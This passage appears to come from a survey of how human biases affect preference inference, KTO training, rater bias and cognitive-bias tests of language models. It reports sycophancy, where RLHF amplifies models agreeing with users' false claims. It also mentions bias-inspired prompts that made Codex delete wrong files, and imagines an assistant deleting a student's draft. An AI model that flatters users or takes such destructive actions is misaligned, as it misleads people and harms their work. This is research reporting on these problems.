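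The argument is weaker in its claim that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann offered only as a conjecture. They reasoned that a sensible pair has to specify the strength of every bias, such as how much more anchoring affects what people will pay for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Tversky found that people gave different answers about the rational choice in a well-known decision puzzle, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even if the conjecture is false, the sensible pair is still no simpler than the degenerate ones or its own reversal.

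To infer what people want, designers need what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. Nobody can deduce these from behavior alone. People must share some of them, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

One possible assumption is about how a person reaches a decision. In one example, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and think the cards favor her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think his hand is better because he seems confident. The two reward functions are exact opposites for this hand. If Alice were a program, code that calculated the odds from her cards would be evidence that she wanted money. For a human Alice, researchers would first have to work out what the activity in her brain represents.

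Even correctly identifying a person's biases is risky. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an assistant that simply maximizes a biased person's reward function can do better by taking decisions away from her.

### Modeling a known bias

A designer can assume that people have one particular bias and build it into the model of how they plan. Owain Evans and colleagues did this for time inconsistency. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, but once the 30 days have passed, some of them take the $100 rather than wait another day. A naive person with this bias may set out for a large reward and stop at a smaller one on the way. A sophisticated person expects the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it. Evans and colleagues inferred the bias and the preferences together, so a lapse didn't have to count as evidence of what the person wanted most.

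An observer who assumes the wrong bias can badly misjudge what a person wants. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work. An observer who assumes that the student overvalues immediate pleasure might instead conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

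In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured how much such mistakes impair inference. They used simulated people because no one has an independent record of a real person's reward function to check the answer against. One of the simulated biases was a version of loss aversion inspired by prospect theory. An observer who wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality sometimes did worse than one who ignored the behavior and kept their initial beliefs. An observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better in many cases than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Modeling loss aversion may therefore still help a designer when its strength is disputed, provided that the people in question are loss-averse at all.

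Biased behavior can reveal more about preferences than rational behavior if the observer has the right model of the bias. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers merging into traffic. Drivers who planned furthest ahead merged in much the same way however much they valued speed, but short-sighted drivers who valued it highly left the road to overtake. The observer got about half of the available information about preferences from the most short-sighted drivers and almost none from the far-sighted ones. In tests on small random environments, every type of bias except loss aversion had this advantage at some strength, so the result does not help with the refused bet.

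### Learning the bias from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a system could learn the bias instead. Their simulated agents moved around 14 × 14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One type of agent was optimal, and five were biased: naive and sophisticated versions of time inconsistency, short-sightedness, and too much or too little confidence that a move would go as intended. The other six were noisy versions of these six types, which chose better actions more often but not always.

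A neural network modeled how the agents planned. In one method, it learned from 7,000 grids with known rewards, and the researchers then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. The second method used no known rewards. The network first learned to imitate an optimal agent, and further training then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together until they fitted the agents' behavior. The score was the percentage of the maximum true reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards.

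| Method | Six agents without noise | Six noisy agents | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that learned the bias, some rewards known | 87% | 92% | 89.5% |
| Network that learned the bias, no rewards known | 87% | 86% | 86.4% |
| Network fixed to Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% | 79.7% |
| Network fixed to optimal behavior | 87% | 47% | 67.0% |
| Exact calculation, modeling an optimal agent | 96% | 48% | 71.9% |

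Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning an agent's bias was "dwarfed" by the errors of planning with a neural network. On optimal agents, exact calculation scored 98.1%, while the network methods scored about 87%. The paper's results support the conclusion only for agents without noise. For those agents, learning the bias did no better than assuming optimal behavior, and exact calculation scored about nine points higher than both.

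On the six noisy agents, the exact method did far worse than the learned planners, falling to 8.7% on two of them. Its model of the agents was wrong, so it treated random missteps as evidence of preferences. Over all twelve agents, the learned planners beat it by 14.5 and 17.6 points. To isolate the effect of approximation, the researchers would have needed an exact planner with the correct bias and noise for each agent.

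Another of their results illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem by showing that a model that predicts what people do can be almost useless for inferring what they want. When the researchers left out the initial training on optimal behavior, the second method earned only 2.6% of the maximum reward, but it predicted 72.4% of the optimal agent's moves on new grids, compared with 63.6% when they included that training. Exact calculation predicted 25.7% of those moves and earned 98.1% of the reward. Several moves are often equally good, which makes high accuracy hard to reach, but the two methods still differ sharply.

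The successful methods also relied on normative assumptions. The researchers assumed that an agent planned the same way on every grid, and either that it was close to optimal or that they knew some of its rewards. The first assumption may fail for a real person, who might have one bias about deadlines and another about money.

### Building the bias into training

Developers of language models use human feedback on a much larger scale. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains a model on pairs of answers in which a person preferred one to the other. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only a label for each answer, desirable or undesirable. The method's loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, is built from parts of prospect theory.

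They began with an implied reward, which measures how much more probable training has made an answer y to a prompt x:

r(x,y) = log[π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is a fixed copy of the model it started from. Prospect theory also requires a reference point, z₀. In this case, z₀ is the average of r over the answers the model would now give, known as the KL divergence. An answer is a gain if its r is above z₀ and a loss if it is below.

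The last part is the value function. Kahneman and Tversky's power curve made training numerically unstable, so Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced it with the S-shaped logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)):

v(x,y) = λ_D σ(β(r − z₀)) if the answer is desirable

v(x,y) = λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r)) if it is undesirable

Loss = average of (λ_y − v(x,y))

The weight λ_D applies to desirable answers and λ_U to undesirable ones, and λ_y is whichever of the two matches the answer's label. The parameter β sets how quickly the curve flattens. With both weights at 1, β = 0.1, r = 5 and z₀ = 1, a desirable answer has a value of σ(0.4) = 0.60 and adds 0.40 to the loss, while an undesirable answer with the same r adds 0.60. Training lowers the loss by making desirable answers more probable and undesirable ones less probable.

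Despite its name, KTO leaves out much of prospect theory. It has no probability weighting, because people never see the full range of answers a model might give. Ethayarajh and colleagues quoted the 1992 estimate of 2.25 for loss aversion but set the weights for desirable and undesirable answers to 1 by default, which removes loss aversion. For unbalanced data, they advised giving the desirable examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the undesirable ones, which if anything is the reverse of loss aversion. The weights also depend on an answer's label rather than on whether it falls above or below the reference point.

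KTO worked well in its developers' tests. One model scored 53.5% on grade-school mathematics problems after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. In a separate comparison, human judges preferred a KTO model's answers to the reference answers 72.9% of the time, against 62.1% for DPO. But *MR-ALIGN* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used KTO as a baseline for factual questions, with mixed results. KTO slightly beat ordinary fine-tuning on one model (35.5% against 34.4%) and lost to it on another (8.5% against 10.9%).

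Good scores don't show that the psychology behind the loss is right. Ethayarajh and colleagues changed parts of the loss one at a time. Removing the reference point lowered the score on mathematics problems by four points, and replacing the S-curve with a straight line lowered the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 52.6% to 6.1%. But the reasoning score also fell, from 52.6% to 30.5%, when they gave undesirable answers twice the weight of desirable ones, the setting closest to the 2.25 estimate.

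The S-curve may help because its flat ends make training nearly ignore examples far from the reference point, some of which are probably mislabeled. This benefit would be unrelated to human perception. Ethayarajh and colleagues offered this explanation themselves, and wrote that a value function for money is "almost certainly different" from how people judge text.

A follow-up paper, *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025), restored a form of probability weighting by limiting how far each word's probability could move from the reference model's. Its versions of DPO and KTO, trained on a fixed set of answers, performed as well as versions trained on fresh ones. Most of the improvement came from regularly updating the reference model, but the limits were needed to close the gap completely. The approach also helped with mathematics, where an answer's correctness doesn't depend on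 how anyone perceives it, so an ordinary technical explanation for the improvement is at least as plausible as a psychological one.

KTO's designers also took a position on the problem of the refused bet by choosing to maximize value as people perceive it. Any distortion in that perception therefore becomes part of the goal.

### Biases of human raters

The labels come from people with biases, such as a preference for agreement, whatever the loss function. Sharma and colleagues found in 2024 that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how training can magnify this tendency. Developers first train a reward model to predict which answers raters prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. In an idealized version,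 the second step multiplies each answer's probability by e^(pressure × reward), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement one point above correction. The model would agree 40% of the time at a pressure of 1 and 65% of the time at a pressure of 2.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement with the user higher than correction. They used factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer, and for each they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the rest, as the theory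 predicts.

The reward models therefore favored the truth on most prompts. However, the experiment measured reward models, not raters, and reward models can add their own errors. For instance, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) raises the possibility that they turn weak patterns in human labels into strong preferences. These results also do not show whether raters reward a confident tone.

Shapira and colleagues proposed subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. In the example above, a penalty of one point would bring agreement back to 20%. They proved that the right penalty prevents any increase in agreement while changing the trained model as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. Papadatos and Freedman had already found that a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a system picked the best of several answers. Developers would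 need a reliable way to detect agreement, and training could favor answers that exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues also suspected that people who rate answers to their own prompts reward their own misconceptions, in which case separate raters would help.

Averaging more ratings reduces random disagreement but leaves any bias the raters share. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found poor agreement between single raters of text, at 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Moderate reliability required about three times as many ratings, and good reliability about nine times as many. The paper also found a strong recency bias when people were given the options one after another. Showing two texts side by side reduces the effect of order, but long audio clips can't be presented this way.

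Raters also seem to favor familiar text, a preference known as typicality bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes research from 2025 that traced the sameness of AI writing partly to this bias. The bias is hard to prevent during data collection. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, attributes many such effects to ordinary human judgment rather than labeling mistakes. The project publishes its data so that researchers can study and correct the biases afterward.

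Correcting for raters' biases requires a standard for what counts as a mistake. When a rater rewards agreement with a false claim, the developer can check the claim against the facts. But a rater who favors familiar prose may simply like it, and the developer has to decide, as with the refused bet, whether that preference is a mistake.

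## Testing language models for human judgment errors

Language models learn from human writing and then from human ratings, and either could pass on human errors of judgment. Researchers test for these errors by giving models the kinds of problems psychologists gave to people. The results matter wherever someone relies on a model's judgment, such as when a developer has one model grade another's answers.

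### How to run a test

A researcher starts by choosing a bias and a standard for judging the model's answers. Some standards are hard to dispute, such as the rule that order should make no difference when a model picks the better of two responses. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, found that order changed the choice in 30% of comparisons for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama 3.3 70B and 66% for Qwen2.5 72B.

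The questions should be new, because the Linda problem and the wheel of fortune probably appear many times in models' training text. A model could reproduce the published answer, or the published mistake, without making any judgment. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, therefore used the United Nations question only to check that the method could detect anchoring, and left it out when ranking models.

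Each question also needs a control version that differs only in the feature suspected of causing the bias. The difference between the two answers measures the effect, and the researcher should record its direction as well as its size. Otherwise, a model whose estimates move away from an anchor would look the same as one whose estimates move toward it.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, wrote new conjunction problems in the style of Linda. One describes Tomasz, who is 34, hikes nearly every weekend with a camera and a field guide, and keeps a notebook of every bird species he has seen. In separate conversations, a model gives the probability of each of these statements:

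- Tomasz is a long-haul truck driver.
- Tomasz is a long-haul truck driver and a member of a birdwatching club.

The score is the probability of the longer statement minus the probability of the shorter one. Under the conjunction rule, it can't be above zero. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gave the longer statement 2%. If it had given the shorter one 1%, the score would be +1 point, a conjunction fallacy, whereas 5% would make the score −3 points, which is consistent with the rule.

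### Borrowing biases to find bugs

Jones and Steinhardt (2022) set an early template for this work in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, a study of computer code generation. They used known human biases to guess how a model might fail, changed a prompt in a way that should trigger the failure, measured the drop in accuracy, and checked the output for signs of the predicted failure.

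Jones and Steinhardt tested Codex, an OpenAI model that completed programs, on 164 programming problems with automatic tests. Codex solved 32.9% of them. They then placed an irrelevant function before each problem, made up of the opening of another problem and a useless line, such as one that prints "Hello world!" or one that does nothing. Accuracy fell to between 2.4% and 10.6%, depending on the line. On average, Codex wrote the useless line into 81% of its solutions, compared with 4.5% when the prompt did not contain it. The copied lines make the study convincing, because a drop in accuracy alone could have had many causes.

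Jones and Steinhardt took this idea from the framing effect. In both cases, an irrelevant change shifts the answer in a predictable direction. But in the disease problem, the experimenters reworded the choice itself, while Jones and Steinhardt kept the problem the same and added unrelated text. Nothing in the code corresponds to a gain, a loss or a reference point. A more ordinary explanation is that Codex had learned to continue code files, and a file with one unfinished function often contains another. Copying the line may then predict the file well without helping the programmer.

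Their anchoring test is closer to the human version. They showed Codex a wrong solution that began like the right one and then looped through the inputs and printed them. When they also supplied at least one line of the correct solution, the loop appeared in 32 to 61% of Codex's answers, many of which did not copy the whole function. Some of those answers were correct, so Codex had combined the loop with a working solution.

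The method was useful whether or not the resemblance to people is more than superficial. Jones and Steinhardt used it to generate prompts that made Codex delete the wrong files.

### Where results stand

Jhang tested much newer models on five biases in October and November 2026. For anchoring, the models answered 50 factual questions after seeing a number that was either 1.5 times the true answer or the true answer divided by 1.5. The prompt said that the number came from an unrelated random-number generator. The anchoring index compares the gap between the two estimates with the gap between the two anchors:

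index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. For a true answer of 600, the anchors are 900 and 400, so estimates of 660 and 600 give an index of 0.12. The same formula gives about 0.31 for the median answers in the original wheel-of-fortune experiment.

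The table shows the average index for each model, along with its average conjunction score on 20 problems like the one about Tomasz.

| Model | Anchoring index, random number | Conjunction score, statements asked separately | Conjunction score, statements asked together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | −1.4 | −3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 | −1.5 | −3.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.04 | 0.1 | −3.3 |
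| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 0.03 | −1.1 | −4.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 | 9.6 | −7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | 13.0 | −2.8 |

GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet and Gemini showed almost no anchoring and no conjunction fallacy on average. Averages can hide errors on individual problems, because a score of −6 on one problem can outweigh a score of +3 on another. The two models with downloadable weights, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B, clearly committed the conjunction fallacy when they saw one statement at a time. Their anchoring results are too uncertain to interpret; the 95% interval for Qwen3-8B runs from about −0.2 to 2.2.

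A model could have a low anchoring index because it already knew the answers. In a preliminary check without anchors, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 80% of the questions correctly. But when the prompt attributed the same random numbers to a reliable reference source, the index rose to 0.43 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.49 for Sonnet, which shows that both models could adjust their estimates but did not do so when the numbers were presented as random. Gemini at high reasoning hardly adjusted its estimates in either case, so its low index may reflect only memorized answers.

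Every model did better on the conjunction problems when given the statements together. For gpt-oss-120b, the average fell from 9.6 points above the limit to 7.8 points below it. Kahneman and Tversky found the same pattern in people.

The base-rate problems were too easy to be informative, because all six configurations came within a few hundredths of a percentage point of the correct answer. The hindsight problems were harder to interpret. When Jhang revealed what had happened and told the models to set it aside, GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet and Gemini gave that outcome a slightly lower probability than before, the opposite of what people do. Without the instruction to set the outcome aside, GPT-6.1 Sol's answers were 48 points higher, but Sonnet's were only 4 points higher. Such a large gap suggests that Gigerenzer's complaint about ambiguous words also applies to tests of models. One model seems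 to have estimated how likely the outcome is given what we now know, and the other how likely it looked at the time.

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) directly compares GPT-5 with people, reusing a study from shortly before the 2020 US presidential election. Participants had estimated the chances that Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win various states and combinations of states. GPT-5 answered the same 78 questions 553 times, each time instructed to respond as a person with one participant's age, gender, education and home state.

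People rated a combination as more probable than at least one of its parts in 58.5% of their conjunction judgments, and GPT-5 did so in 18.8%. Double errors, in which the combination was rated more probable than both parts, made up 37% of people's errors and 0.5% of GPT-5's.

Any excess counted as an error, however small, so imprecise use of the response slider would have added to the human error total. GPT-5's training data also included text written after the election, but the model can't just have repeated the results, because it gave Trump the better chance in Georgia, which Biden won.

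### Where the errors come from

The simplest explanation for human biases in language models is that people's writing reflects their biases, and a model that learns to predict the writing reproduces them. Yechiam and Tarabeih tested whether models also copy a bias from text that describes it as a bias.

Researchers showed GPT-4o the abstract of one of three analyses of human loss aversion and told it to answer using only that text. They then offered it coin tosses with a $6 prize and various possible losses. After an abstract reporting that people weigh losses 1.96 times as heavily as gains, GPT-4o's choices implied a weight of 1.79. After one reporting a weight of 1.07, its choices implied 1.04, and with no abstract they implied 1.09. The effect was in the same direction but weaker when GPT-4o read the full papers and when Qwen 2.5 read the abstracts. In another experiment, both models imitated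 the choices of a made-up group of 43 people about as closely as those of a group of 10,583.

Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that papers about biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies for language models. Their experiments put the papers in the prompt, so they don't show that training on such papers has this effect. Telling a model to use only a paper about loss-averse people also comes close to asking it to answer as those people would. A proper test would compare models trained with and without such papers.

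Another explanation is that models respond to associations between particular words. Jhang cites a 2024 study in which models made fewer errors on a modified Linda problem after researchers replaced the trigger words with meaningless codes. This result fits the explanation, but it fits representativeness equally well, since nobody can judge how closely Linda resembles a meaningless code.

Huang and colleagues looked for biases in models' activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. They gave models pairs of prompts, one recommending a mental shortcut and the other warning against it. A simple classifier given the activations correctly identified the prompt 97.8% of the time. This alone is weak evidence of bias, since the classifier may have detected the advice instead.

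The researchers' stronger evidence comes from changing the activations. Shifting them away from the pattern associated with the shortcut reduced the share of biased answers by 26 to 32%. Llama's scores on other benchmarks barely fell, but Qwen's dropped by up to 19 points when the researchers targeted judgment biases. The patterns in the two models were almost unrelated, so two models can make similar errors through different internal patterns.

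### Models as stand-ins for people

Some researchers use language models as cheap substitutes for human subjects. The case for this rests on replications such as the large-scale one by Cui, Li and Zhou, who reran published psychology and management experiments in 2025. In Valencia-Clavijo's summary, the models reproduced several established biases, but the size and statistical properties of the effects could differ from those in people.

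A model can easily match the direction of a published effect, particularly if the publication was in its training data. The loss-aversion experiments show that a model's choices can closely follow whichever paper is in its prompt. Agreement with old experiments is therefore weak evidence that a model would predict the result of a new one.

The election study shows that simulated participants can fail to reproduce human errors. A researcher who had questioned only the 553 simulated voters would have concluded that double conjunction errors almost never happen, but they made up about 22% of the real participants' judgments. The researcher would also have missed how inconsistent people were. The probabilities of the four possible combinations of winners in two states should add up to 100%, but people's totals were off by an average of 125 percentage points, compared with about 0.1 for GPT-5.

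The simulated voters also varied less than real ones. Age, gender and education had no reliable effect on how often GPT-5 made conjunction errors. Its rates of conjunction errors and of the matching errors with "or" were almost perfectly correlated (0.97), while in people they were unrelated (0.03). Imannezhad and colleagues warn that GPT-5's low error rates may partly explain that correlation.

If models keep getting better at probability, they will become less suitable for studying human mistakes. Instructions to imitate people may not fix this, since GPT-5 had such instructions, including one to give intuitive first impressions.

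### Does longer reasoning work like System 2?

*Why Daniel Kahneman Is Really Excited About AI* (Leaf, 2017) reports Kahneman's January 2017 comments on AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten a leading Go champion the year before. He called Go a game of intuition and said that AI seemed to be mimicking the intuitive skills of System 1. He found this remarkable because he thought logical deliberation was much easier to program. The comparison with System 1 fits only part of AlphaGo, which also searched through possible sequences of moves before choosing one.

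Developers have since built reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate text before they answer. People often compare this text to System 2. If the comparison is right, biases that come from quick judgments should shrink as a model reasons for longer.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested that prediction with 12,350 calls to seven models from four developers. The models answered 30 questions about business decisions, five for each of six biases, with different limits on how much they could reason. Scores ran from −1 to 1, and a positive score meant that a model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's answers do.

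Reasoning models were no less biased than comparable models that answered directly, and no model's bias fell reliably as it reasoned for longer. Anchoring was the only bias that was clearly in the same direction as in humans, with an average score of 0.16. Framing was in the opposite direction, with a score of −0.34. Asking models to repeat the numbers in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring slightly on all five questions, but the effect was not quite statistically significant.

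This is weaker evidence against the System 2 comparison than it first appears. Five questions per bias can reveal only large effects, and the models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, were well behind the best available when the paper came out in October 2026. The limits also did little to control how much the models reasoned. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens (words or pieces of words) at every setting above zero, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often ignored their limits. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 followed them, and it averaged at most 620 tokens.

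The standard for bias is also a problem, because Kraishan counted any shift between the two versions of a question as bias, whichever way it went. The largest shifts were on the loss-aversion questions, where the models tended to answer in the opposite direction from people. Kraishan notes that someone who maximized expected value would do the same. If the models were doing this, part of the bias that longer reasoning did not remove may have been good judgment.

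Jhang found that reasoning greatly improved models' answers to problems with a definite numerical answer. Four models without built-in reasoning had an average error of 5.05 percentage points on probability problems. When the prompt asked them to work through the arithmetic, the error fell to 0.76 points. Another set of problems presented the same facts as either success rates or failure rates, and the wording changed the answers by an average of 9.2 points. Working through the arithmetic eliminated that difference.

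Writing out steps therefore helps when a model can turn a question into a calculation. Business decisions can rarely be reduced to a formula, and writing more text gives a model no obvious way to detect an anchor's influence on its answer. The System 2 label covers both kinds of problem, so it is not a good predictor of when longer reasoning will help.

### Kahneman on machine judgment

In an interview for the *Observer*, Adams (2021) asked Daniel Kahneman about the dangers of replacing human judgment with AI. Kahneman said he had learned never to make forecasts, but he predicted massive disruption and said AI was clearly going to win against human intelligence. He wondered what would happen to human leaders once an AI had demonstrably better business judgment. He also expected people to hold machines to a higher standard, because an AI's mistake "looks completely foolish to humans, or almost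 evil".

The interview was about *Noise*, Kahneman's book with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Noise is unwanted variation between decisions that should be the same, such as different sentences for the same crime. Unlike a bias, it has no consistent direction. A fixed formula avoids noise because it always gives the same answer to the same case.

Language models usually lack this advantage, because they generate text partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. Kraishan had to ask every question ten times and average the answers. Averaging reduces noise, but anchors still shifted the averages for all seven models.
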